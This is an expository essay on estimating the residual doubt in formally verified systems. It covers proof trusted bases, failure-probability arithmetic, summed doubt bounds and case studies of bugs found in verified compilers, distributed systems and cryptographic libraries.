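# Quantifying the doubt that remains in formally verified systems

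## What a proof establishes and how failure is measured

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Engineers apply it mainly to software and hardware whose failure would be expensive or deadly, such as operating-system kernels and the compilers that translate flight-control code. A proof covers every input that the model contains, whereas a test tries only some of the inputs a program could meet. The method has a good record. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that Csmith, a tool that generates test programs, found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers, but none in the verified parts of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof.

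Verified systems still fail sometimes, and regulators who license reactors or aircraft want to know how likely failure is. Estimating that likelihood requires logic to determine what a proof establishes and reliability engineering to measure how often systems fail.

### One program and its theorem

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list. The program keeps two markers, *low* and *high*, around the part of the list where the item could still be. It looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the item, and repeats until it finds the item or has nothing left to search.

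A specification for this program might require that, for any list in increasing order and any key *k*, the program stops and returns a position that holds *k* if there is one, or reports "absent" if there is none. The theorem is that the program meets this specification. Its proof uses an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop. The invariant here is that if *k* is in the list, it lies between *low* and *high*. This is true at the start because the markers enclose the whole list. Each pass preserves it because in a sorted list everything before a too-small entry is also too small. The enclosed part shrinks on every pass, so the loop ends. The whole argument relies on the midpoint, (*low* + *high*)/2 rounded down, lying between *low* and *high*.

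That is obviously true for mathematical whole numbers, but it can be false for the numbers in a computer. An ordinary integer in Java cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion. If a list has 1,600,000,001 entries and the key is in the upper half, then after the first pass *low* is 800,000,001 and *high* is 1,600,000,000. Their sum exceeds the limit and wraps round to a negative number, so the program tries to read entry −947,483,647.

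Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in the textbook *Programming Pearls* contained this fault. So did the version Bloch wrote for Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bloch concluded that programmers must test as well as prove. That is sound advice, but Bentley did test, and in the 1980s hardly anyone could have tried a list of a billion entries.

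Bentley's reasoning was valid for integers with no upper limit. The error was in the environment model, the assumptions a proof makes about hardware, inputs, users and physical surroundings. If the model had included 32-bit integers, the proof would have failed at the midpoint step, exposing the bug. Computing the midpoint as *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2 avoids the overflow. Even the repaired theorem assumes that the list is sorted, that the compiler translates the program faithfully, and that nothing else changes the list during the search.

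### How a computer checks a proof

People now write large proofs in a proof assistant, a tool such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The user defines the program to be verified, states the theorem, and builds the proof with tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify". The tactics assemble a proof term, a complete record of the argument in a small formal language. A separate component, the kernel, checks the term.

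In Lean and Rocq, that check is a kind of type checking. Every expression has a type; for example, the number 3 has the type "natural number". A theorem's statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions that have that type. The kernel works out the proof term's type from its parts and accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement the user wrote. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that tactics need no trust, however complicated they are, because a faulty tactic can only produce a term that the kernel rejects. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion, and it lets the part that everyone must trust stay small. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, takes about 400 lines of code (Hales 2014, *Developments in Formal Proofs*), and every theorem in the system passes through it. Kernels occasionally have bugs too, and Lean's developers fixed one in July 2026.

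A proof establishes something narrower than "the program works". The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from that of what its statement means. Even after the strictest check it describes, the user must still assume that the logic is sound, the kernel implements it properly, the checking tool and its sandbox work, and the person who wrote the statement wrote the right one. Anyone who runs the program also relies on the compiler, the operating system and the chip. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the running system, but that nobody has proved does so.

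### Counting failures

Reliability engineers measure how often a system fails in use. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a plant event that should trigger a reactor's emergency shutdown system. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, had to have a pfd no worse than 10⁻³, or one failure in a thousand demands. For a system that works continuously, such as an aircraft's flight control, failure rate per hour is a better measure.

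Software can have a failure rate even though programs do not wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli accepted that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but argued that its failures occur at random because the inputs it receives from the world are random.

The pfd therefore depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands a system meets in use. If the profile gives demand *x* the probability *q*(*x*), the pfd is the sum of *q*(*x*) over all demands on which the program fails. Counting only this bug, the faulty binary search has a pfd of zero for a user whose lists never approach a billion entries, but it could have a pfd well above zero for a company that indexes the web.

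How small a pfd has to be depends on how many demands are coming. If demands are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, worked this out for three hypothetical products over their whole service lives, counting each flight or car trip as one demand:

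| System | Demands over its life | No failure if pfd is 10⁻³ | No failure if pfd is 10⁻⁷ | No failure if pfd is 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system, 30 years | 60 | 0.94 | 0.999994 | 0.99999994 |
| Flight-critical system on 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | about 0 | 0.698 | 0.9964 |
| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 0.05 |

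Extreme targets come from this kind of arithmetic. The most quoted is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that this still leaves about a one in ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Because an aircraft has many critical systems, they did not consider the requirement unreasonable.

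### Chance and ignorance

A pfd describes chance in the world, and an assessor is usually also unsure what the pfd is. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. Which list the next user will search is aleatory, because no study of the code will predict it. Whether the code contains an overflow fault is epistemic, because the answer is already fixed. Nobody seems to have known in 2000 whether Java's library had the fault, but a careful enough reader could have found out.

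Bayes' theorem is a standard way to calculate how far evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their belief about the failure rate before seeing the evidence. They multiply the prior probability of each possible rate by the probability of the evidence given that rate, then rescale the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, which is the belief the assessor should hold after seeing the evidence.

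### What testing can show

Suppose a program handles *n* independent demands, drawn from its operational profile, without a single failure. If its pfd were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and for any larger pfd the chance would be smaller still. Once (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most *α*, the tester can exclude a pfd of *p* or more at confidence 1 − *α*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln *α* / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −ln *α* / *p*

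for small *p*. That is about 3/*p* demands at 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* at 99%. The Sizewell figure of 10⁻³ would take some 3,000 clean demands at 95%, or 4,600 at 99%, which is laborious but possible. (Confidence of 95% does not mean a 95% probability that the program is good enough. It means that a program with a pfd of *p* or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty.)

The same reasoning applies to continuous operation, with hours in place of demands, but the testing it requires is infeasible. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes on the order of 10⁹ failure-free hours, or more than 114,000 years, and 95% confidence takes three times as long. Butler and Finelli considered running many copies at once. If a system is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions, the average wait for a first failure at that rate is 10¹⁰ hours. Running ten copies reduces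 the wait to about 114,000 years, and running 10,000 reduces it to 114 years, but they remarked that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day, with tests that take a tenth of a second each, would need a little over a year of testing. Flight controls process ten inputs a second or more, so there is no idle time to skip.

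Another hope was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to a program from an earlier experiment. It implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the predicted failure rate was low enough, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones are hard to find and improve reliability very little when fixed individually.

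Redundancy looks more promising in theory, but the calculation assumes that versions fail independently, which is itself a claim about very rare events. If three teams separately write the same program, the three versions vote, and each fails independently once in a million executions, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. Butler and Finelli give a case in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours but coincident failures, contrary to the assumption, occur once in 10⁷ hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no coincident failure, and testers who assumed independence would estimate a failure rate hundreds of times too low. The assumption has not held up well where researchers have been able to measure it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts.

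The Bayesian calculation does not make testing sufficient either. Littlewood and Strigini represented the prior by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, *a* and *b*. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving *t* more is ((*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ. For an assessor who starts from one version of complete ignorance (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), this reduces to *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has even odds of lasting a thousand more. Even odds of lasting 10⁹ hours require 10⁹ hours of testing. An assessor with a stronger prior can reach the same odds with less testing, but only because of the prior. With *a* = 1, the median time to failure is *b* before the test and *b* + *t*₀ after a test without failure. Someone who wants a median of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must therefore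 start with a prior median of 999,000 hours.

All these figures also assume that the tests follow the operational profile. For example, decades of failure-free runs on short lists would have been no evidence that Bentley's program worked on long ones.

### A theorem and a target

The strong belief therefore has to come from something other than testing, and a proof is the natural candidate. Littlewood and Strigini saw two obstacles. The first is that proofs can contain errors. One could in principle give a proof a probability of being wrong, but if it turned out to be wrong, we would still not know how often the program fails, which might be almost never or all the time. They thought better tools would reduce that problem. The second obstacle, which they considered deeper, is that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, while accidents happen to the product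 itself. In 1993, more than a decade before CompCert, they judged that there were no real problems for which proof gave practically complete assurance.

Regulators have mostly avoided the difficulty. The airliner target of 10⁻⁹ excluded software faults. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could support one, and prescribed good development practice and documentation instead. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, the people who build or approve life-critical software see an extra verification step as raising the chance that the software has no dangerous defects, a property some engineers call perfection, rather than as lowering a bound on the failure rate.

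Both kinds of statement end up in the assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use (called a safety case when the claim is about safety). Its top-level claim is often a probability about the world, such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. The proof meant to provide much of the evidence gives a yes-or-no result about a model, not a probability. To connect them, the assessor needs to estimate the residual doubt, which is the probability that the safety claim is false even though a computer has checked its proof. For a verified binary search in 1986, the assessor would have had to estimate the probability that machine integers behave differently from the integers in the proof and that some user would one day have a list long enough for the difference to matter.

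## Stating the claim and listing the ways it can be false

Assessing a verified system begins with a claim about the world that is precise enough to turn out false. Suppose a nuclear plant relies on a software function that reads temperature and pressure sensors and must order the control rods in before either reading becomes dangerous. The plant will run for 40 years, a demand comes about once a year, and the regulator wants a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at most 10⁻⁴. At exactly 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least one failure in 40 demands is about 0.4%. The developers have a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification.

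A claim that would matter to the regulator is that the function orders a shutdown in time on every demand this plant can produce. "The function is safe" is too vague to assess, and "the program meets its specification" is precise but concerns a model. The claim about shutdown is absolute, while the regulator's target is a number. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes absolute claims from numerical ones. A numerical claim, such as "the pfd is below 10⁻⁴", includes the number. For an absolute claim, such as "the system has no faults", the assessor separately estimates the probability that it is true.

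The wording of a claim can determine whether a proof helps support it. seL4 is an operating-system kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that it keeps secrets confidential, assuming that their model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can leak. The model leaves out timing channels, so that assumption is false, as seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges. Anyone claiming that seL4 never leaks secrets would therefore have to put the doubt about the environment model at 1, but could put it much lower for a claim restricted to leaks through the kernel's own storage.

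### From the theorem to the plant

The proof implies the claim about the reactor if four conditions hold:

- The proof is sound, so the program as modelled really does meet the specification.
- The specification is right, so a system that meets it does what the plant needs.
- The environment model is right, so the sensors, processor and reactor behave as the proof assumes.
- The running system matches the verified one, so the code in the plant does what the code in the proof does.

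Together these conditions entail the claim, so if the claim is false, at least one of them has failed. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, divide the conditions differently. They separate the soundness of the checker from the consistency of the logic, and they combine the environment and the running system into one question of whether the model fits what people deployed. They also observe that every proof in a given logic shares the doubt about that logic's consistency, a question logicians have studied for a century, whereas the fit has to be tested on each deployed system.

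Headings this broad do not tell an assessor what to check. For that, the assumptions that verification teams publish are a better guide. seL4's list is a good model because it is specific. For example, it gives the amount of assembly code that the proof takes on trust (about 340 lines on ARM processors) and the amount of start-up code (about 1,200 lines). A second model is the September 2026 verification of parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, translated 16,700 lines of Rust code into Lean and proved them correct, with AI agents writing most of the proofs. Nobody has to trust the agents, because Lean checks what they write, but plenty of other things need trust. Sorted under the four conditions, the main assumptions look like this:

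| Source of doubt | seL4 | SymCrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Higher-order logic is consistent; the proof assistant and the tools that check the binary work | Lean's kernel is sound, and so are two tactics that rely on compiled code |
| Specification | Not on the list | The Lean text matches the published standards; the theorems capture the intended behaviour |
| Environment model | Processor, caches and memory behave as the model predicts; no other device overwrites the kernel's memory | The hardware works; the axioms for its special instructions are right; callers respect the stated conditions |
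| Running system | Assembly and start-up code are correct | The translation from Rust to Lean is faithful; the Rust compiler works |

SymCrypt's users have to trust a compiler, but seL4's users don't have to on some processors, because an automatic tool verifies the compiled code. Tactics normally don't need to be trusted, but SymCrypt's proofs use two that do, so the doubt about the proof extends beyond Lean's kernel.

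The gap in the seL4 column matters most because someone assessing a safety claim has to consider whether the theorem is the one users wanted, even though a list of the proof's assumptions can reasonably leave that out. An older project page from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, does warn that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture. The configuration also needs checking. According to *Which code is verified?*, an answer on the seL4 forum, the choice of processor determines which source files the proof covers, so someone who builds the kernel for the wrong processor may be running unverified code.

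### Adding the doubts

Since the claim can be false only if a condition fails, the residual doubt has a simple upper bound:

*P*(claim false) ≤ *P*(proof unsound) + *P*(specification wrong) + *P*(environment model wrong) + *P*(running system differs from the verified one)

As an illustration, suppose the doubt for the shutdown function is 10⁻⁴ for the proof, 10⁻² for the specification and 5 × 10⁻³ for the environment model. If we also assume for now that the plant runs exactly the system that the developers verified, the last term is zero and the sum is 0.0151.

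The bound does not require the errors to be independent. Suppose there are 10,000 equally credible ways the world might be, and the proof is unsound in one of them, the specification is wrong in 100, and the environment model is wrong in 50. At least one of the three is wrong in 151 cases if these groups do not overlap, and in fewer if they do. Overlap is likely in practice, since an engineer who misunderstands the reactor may well get both the specification and the environment model wrong. If every error fell within the 100 cases with a wrong specification, the total would be 100. If the errors were independent, the total would be about 150.5, so assuming independence would barely lower the bound of 151.

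Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state the general theorem that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. They add that if the argument needs every premise, the uncertainty can be as large as the sum, so a tighter bound requires further assumptions. The bound also weakens as the argument gets longer. With 100 essential premises, each 1% doubtful, the sum is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the conclusion's probability is at least 0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accordingly describes the method as relatively pessimistic and recommends it for small arguments whose parts are all well supported.

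The sum also shows where more work would help. Making the proof checker ten times more reliable would reduce the total only from 0.0151 to 0.01501, while halving the doubt about the specification would reduce it to 0.0101. seL4 gives no numbers but similarly advises people who worry about the proof to worry instead about the assumptions about hardware and unverified code, which are much more likely to cause trouble than the logic or the prover.

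The figure of 0.0151 bounds the probability that the function can fail on some demand that the plant can produce. Whether it can is a fixed fact that the assessor does not know. The figure is not a pfd, because it does not measure how often the function would fail. If the specification overlooked a type of event that makes up one demand in a million, the claim would be false, yet the pfd would be 10⁻⁶, a hundred times better than the target. If the specification had the pressure limit in the wrong units, the function might miss every demand. It would therefore be a mistake to compare 0.0151 with 10⁻⁴ and conclude that the function is 151 times too dangerous. Deriving a pfd from the doubt also requires an estimate of how often the function fails if the claim is false.

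### What an omitted item does

The bound holds only if the list is complete. If an assessor overlooks a condition whose doubt is 0.02, the valid bound for the shutdown function is 0.0351, but the calculation still gives 0.0151. That result may be too low, even though it looks cautious because adding doubts is a pessimistic method. The four headings are broad enough to cover everything, so in practice omissions happen inside a heading. For example, an assessor estimating the doubt about the environment model might consider the processor, the sensors and the power supply, but overlook a device that can write directly to memory.

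A published list of assumptions can omit some that the proofs depend on. In 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it and a partner had verified 62 instructions of SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine that produces cryptographic proofs that it ran a program correctly. The announcement listed several assumptions, including the soundness of Lean's kernel and the consistency of memory. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examined the Lean files and recorded four axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) and every hypothesis attached to the theorems. The hypothesis for one jump instruction excluded inputs that the official standard allows, and SP1 failed on them. In all, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs. An assessor should therefore take the list from the theorems themselves, because somebody has to check everything they assume.

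Bloomfield and Rushby would make completeness an explicit claim that needs its own evidence. Where that evidence is missing, they suggest a placeholder reading "something missing here", and for early trial calculations they give it 1% confidence. That would add a doubt of 0.99 to the four-part sum and make the bound useless, as it should be when the argument has an unexamined gap. They also say that adding doubts is sound when a step is not deductive, but this holds only if the gap between the premises and the conclusion has its own entry in the sum. Otherwise, the doubt about the conclusion can exceed the sum, because the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false.

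### When the calculation is more doubtful than the event

The same problem affects any calculation of a very small risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report on the chance of a catastrophe *X* really gives the chance of *X* if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | sound) *P*(sound) + *P*(*X* | flawed) *P*(flawed)

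Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds 10⁻⁶ to the reader's estimate, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the calculation to one in a trillion would barely change that total.

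More extreme figures are even less informative. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. If the argument behind that figure had even one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the figure could be right only if the probability of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁶, and nobody could support such a number.

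If *X* means that the claim about the shutdown function is false, and "sound" means that all four conditions hold, then a formal proof is the limiting case in which *P*(*X* | sound) is zero and all the doubt comes from the second term. The four-part sum is a bound on *P*(flawed), and using it as a bound on *P*(*X*) assumes the worst case, that any flaw makes the claim false. This assumption is often too harsh, since a program may be correct even though its proof is not. Showing that only half of such flaws make the claim false could halve the 0.0151, but Ord and colleagues consider *P*(*X* | flawed) the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

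One objection is that doubt about an argument should be able to lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Another is that any argument might be flawed, so no new argument can remove all doubt. They accept this but reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, and that some remaining doubt is acceptable if it is small compared with the stakes. A third is that the method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They answer that when an act has no plausible way of destroying the world, not doing it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the expected losses balance out. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's 10⁻⁹ is right, the remaining 10% chance that the risk is 10⁻⁶ gives about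 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

Their evidence on how often arguments are flawed is weaker than the formula. They cite an analysis of biomedical papers that found a raw retraction rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ and estimated that the rate would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, and many flawed papers are never retracted, so the figure is at best a rough guide to serious errors in one field. For arithmetic, they use data from hospitals, where about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. From this they judge that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is not unreasonable for risk analysts, but this is a guess, because risk analysts do different work from hospital staff.

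They then consider a safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which took around 30 steps to reach a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The chance that it contained a mistake would be 0.3% at one error per 10,000 steps, or 3% at the rate they took from hospitals. The analysis did turn out to have a flaw, which went unnoticed for five years of the collider's operation. It overlooked that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. But the corrected analysis put the risk from accelerators even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year, so the rate of flawed arguments should not be used as the rate of false conclusions.

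These figures show that no single argument of this kind can justify a probability of 10⁻⁹, but they do not supply the numbers for the shutdown function. A human error rate for arithmetic of one per 10,000 steps would make a formal proof of 100,000 steps almost certainly wrong, but it does not apply to a proof assistant, which checks every step. Ord and colleagues separate errors of calculation from errors in the model and in the underlying theory, and a proof assistant removes hardly any model or theory errors. Machine-checked arithmetic would not have revealed their example of a modelling error, the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model.

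## Where bugs were found in systems that had been proved correct

The bugs found in verified systems give an assessor some idea of which doubts deserve most attention. Most were in unverified code between the verified part and the outside world. Fewer were in specifications, and no proof assistant's kernel accepted a false theorem in the cases below.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems whose developers had proved that the code follows its protocol. A distributed system runs on several servers at once and keeps its data consistent when a server or the network fails, and its protocol is the set of rules by which the servers agree. The researchers read the code, duplicated and reordered network packets, and made disk operations fail. In more than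 eight months of searching, they found 16 bugs, but none in how the systems carried out their protocols. Mature unverified systems, by contrast, had many protocol bugs.

In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources. The objection is fair if the question is whether proofs are worth the resources they take, but it matters less to someone who already has a proof and wants to know where to look for bugs.

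CompCert, the verified C compiler, has a similar record. Some of its bugs could have produced wrong machine code without warning, but Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, found that none of the known ones were in the verified parts. The Csmith tests that Yang and colleagues published in 2011 are consistent with this finding.

Bugs in proved systems lie outside the proofs partly by definition, because a valid proof rules out bugs in whatever it covers. An assessor can still learn from the record how much lies outside the proofs and how often people are mistaken about where the proofs stop.

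### Unverified code next to the proof

Eleven of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the users. For example, Verdi's shim treated each read from the network as a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of a request had arrived. Verdi also discarded its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can drop or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer one.

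IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs. The interface parts of such systems are usually a few hundred lines long, so they are easy to test. The researchers built a toolkit for testing them that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

Most of CompCert's bugs were in the last stage of the compiler, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé attribute them to tedious work and a lack of systematic tests. Programmers got operands in the wrong order, missed cases, or let two files that describe the same instruction drift apart. Two more bugs were in the unverified part of the front end, which reads the C program. Monniaux and Boulmé remark that academics put much effort into removing other trusted parts, such as the tool that turns Coq code into OCaml code, where nobody had found a bug that affected CompCert. (Coq is the former name of Rocq.)

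Cryptographic libraries provide more recent examples. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presented thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen (called CE Labs in the paper's current version). Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a byte-order mistake on some processors, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal's protection against quantum computers. Another was in hpke-rs, where a 32-bit message counter wraps round to zero, so the library reuses a number that must never repeat under the same key. With a common cipher, this reuse lets an attacker forge messages.

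AI agents now write verified software too, and the boundary is just as easy to misjudge there. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that in April 2026 another AI agent fuzzed the library, running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The agent found two bugs in 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours.

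One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives. That code reads a size from the file's header and requests that much memory without checking the size, so a 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes crashes the program. No theorem covered the archive code. The blog post acknowledges this, but it also describes the code under test, which included the archive code, as "purely the verified code".

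### Specifications that were wrong or incomplete

An error in a specification can be harmless today and still mean that the proof guarantees less than people think. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to execute each request exactly once, although the code did so. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable that feature, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap but disagreed that it was a bug. They said they had known about it and that their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear.

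In the other specification bug, an example program for Chapar was supposed to check that a photo was visible to anyone who could see the post announcing it. The check tested the post instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

According to Vafeiadi Bila (2024), the processor designer Arm used the proof assistant HOL4 to verify the specification of its Realm Management Monitor. This firmware manages realms, the protected areas in which Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture runs software. For each command, the specification gives conditions that must hold before and after it runs. *Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) describes how Arm also uses those conditions to check the C code with a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible behaviours for violations. The model checker found several errors in the code, which Arm's engineers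 confirmed and fixed.

The specification itself has also needed corrections. The release notes from Arm (2024) include a fix to how one command copies a value into a processor register and a new ban on an input that another command had accepted. It is unclear whether Arm's proofs covered those passages, so the counts below exclude this case. A proof about a specification can show that its rules have a desirable property, such as keeping realms apart, but not that they include every rule users need. The proof also applies only to the version verified.

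### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen advertised libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) singled out that phrase when it disclosed the first bugs on 5 February. Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's company, sells cryptographic audits, so both sides had a commercial interest in the argument.

A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that verified libraries do have bugs, but that over a decade these had repeatedly turned up in unverified stubs and wrappers while large verified components stayed free of bugs. He had seen this in HACL*, an older verified library whose code libcrux reuses. He noted that libcrux was a pre-release library and only partly verified. He acknowledged two of the reported bugs, both in unverified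 code, and wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code."

People disagreed about whether a failure in unverified code counts against the verified library that contains it. The byte-order mistake was in a fallback for special processor instructions, which the proofs didn't cover. Symbolic Software (2026) called describing the bug as outside the verified code "technically accurate and practically misleading", because the people whose decryption failed were using the library as a whole. Symbolic Software is right if the safety claim is about the running system, since the bug makes that claim false even if the proof is flawless.

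The other disagreement was about the verified code itself. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* answered Bhargavan with three errors in the specification and proofs of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. The first concerns rounding. ML-KEM shortens numbers to *d* bits and later expands a shortened value *y* to the whole number nearest 3329*y*/2ᵈ. To round a division by *N* to the nearest whole number, a program adds *N*/2 before dividing and drops the remainder, so the right formula is

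(3329*y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down.

Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Somebody had evidently copied 1664 from the shortening step, where it is correct because that step divides by 3329. For *d* = 1 and *y* = 1, the specification gives 2496 and the standard gives 1665. For *d* = 11, the two agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible values, so Symbolic Software overstated the error when it wrote that they disagree on every input.

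The second error was a missing step in the specification of encryption. Without it, the specification added numbers in a transformed representation, similar to describing a sound by its frequencies, to numbers in the ordinary representation, which gives a meaningless result.

In both cases the program was correct but the specification was wrong, so an attempt to finish the proofs would have failed and exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software argued that even finished proofs would only have shown that the code matches a wrong definition, but correct code does not match a wrong definition. The mistakes survived because Cryspen's build system "admitted" the proofs for the relevant module, meaning it accepted them without checking.

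The third error was a false lemma, an intermediate step in a proof. According to the lemma, a function that extracts 12-bit numbers (0 to 4095) returns only numbers that fit in one bit. This too seems to have been a copying error, this time from the lemma for 1-bit numbers. The build system classed the module as slow and skipped its proofs unless someone changed a setting, and Symbolic Software found no script or automated test that changed it. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module as fully verified, while a comment at the top of the file gave it a weaker status. Bhargavan had written in his post that any change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it.

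Neither side was wholly right about whether the verified code was affected. None of these three errors made the program produce a wrong result, so they do not contradict Bhargavan's sentence if it is about the program. They do contradict the status page, which an assessor would have relied on. A proof that nobody has run gives no reason to lower the doubt about the code. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, puts the share of deployed ML-KEM code with checked proofs at only 58.4%.

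Kobeissi adds a fourth error of this kind, a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. The error undermined proofs about the code's Intel AVX2 version. He sorts the thirteen vulnerabilities into five types of failure at the boundary of verification, and finds the same types in the verified part of AWS's cryptographic library. The two projects differ in three ways that an assessor can check without understanding any cryptography: how systematically they document the boundary, whether they run the proofs automatically when the code changes, and how clearly they tell users what the proofs cover.

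### Compilers, runtimes and hardware

Verified source code still depends on the system that runs it. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code crashed the server when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function calls itself once for every missing request, and it ran out of stack memory. Its logic was correct, but the verification did not cover its memory use.

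The second lean-zip bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If a file specifies a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program tries to read the data into a 23-byte space. This is the same kind of overflow as in Java's binary search, but in the code that the verified program runs on. According to kirancodes.me, the Lean bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

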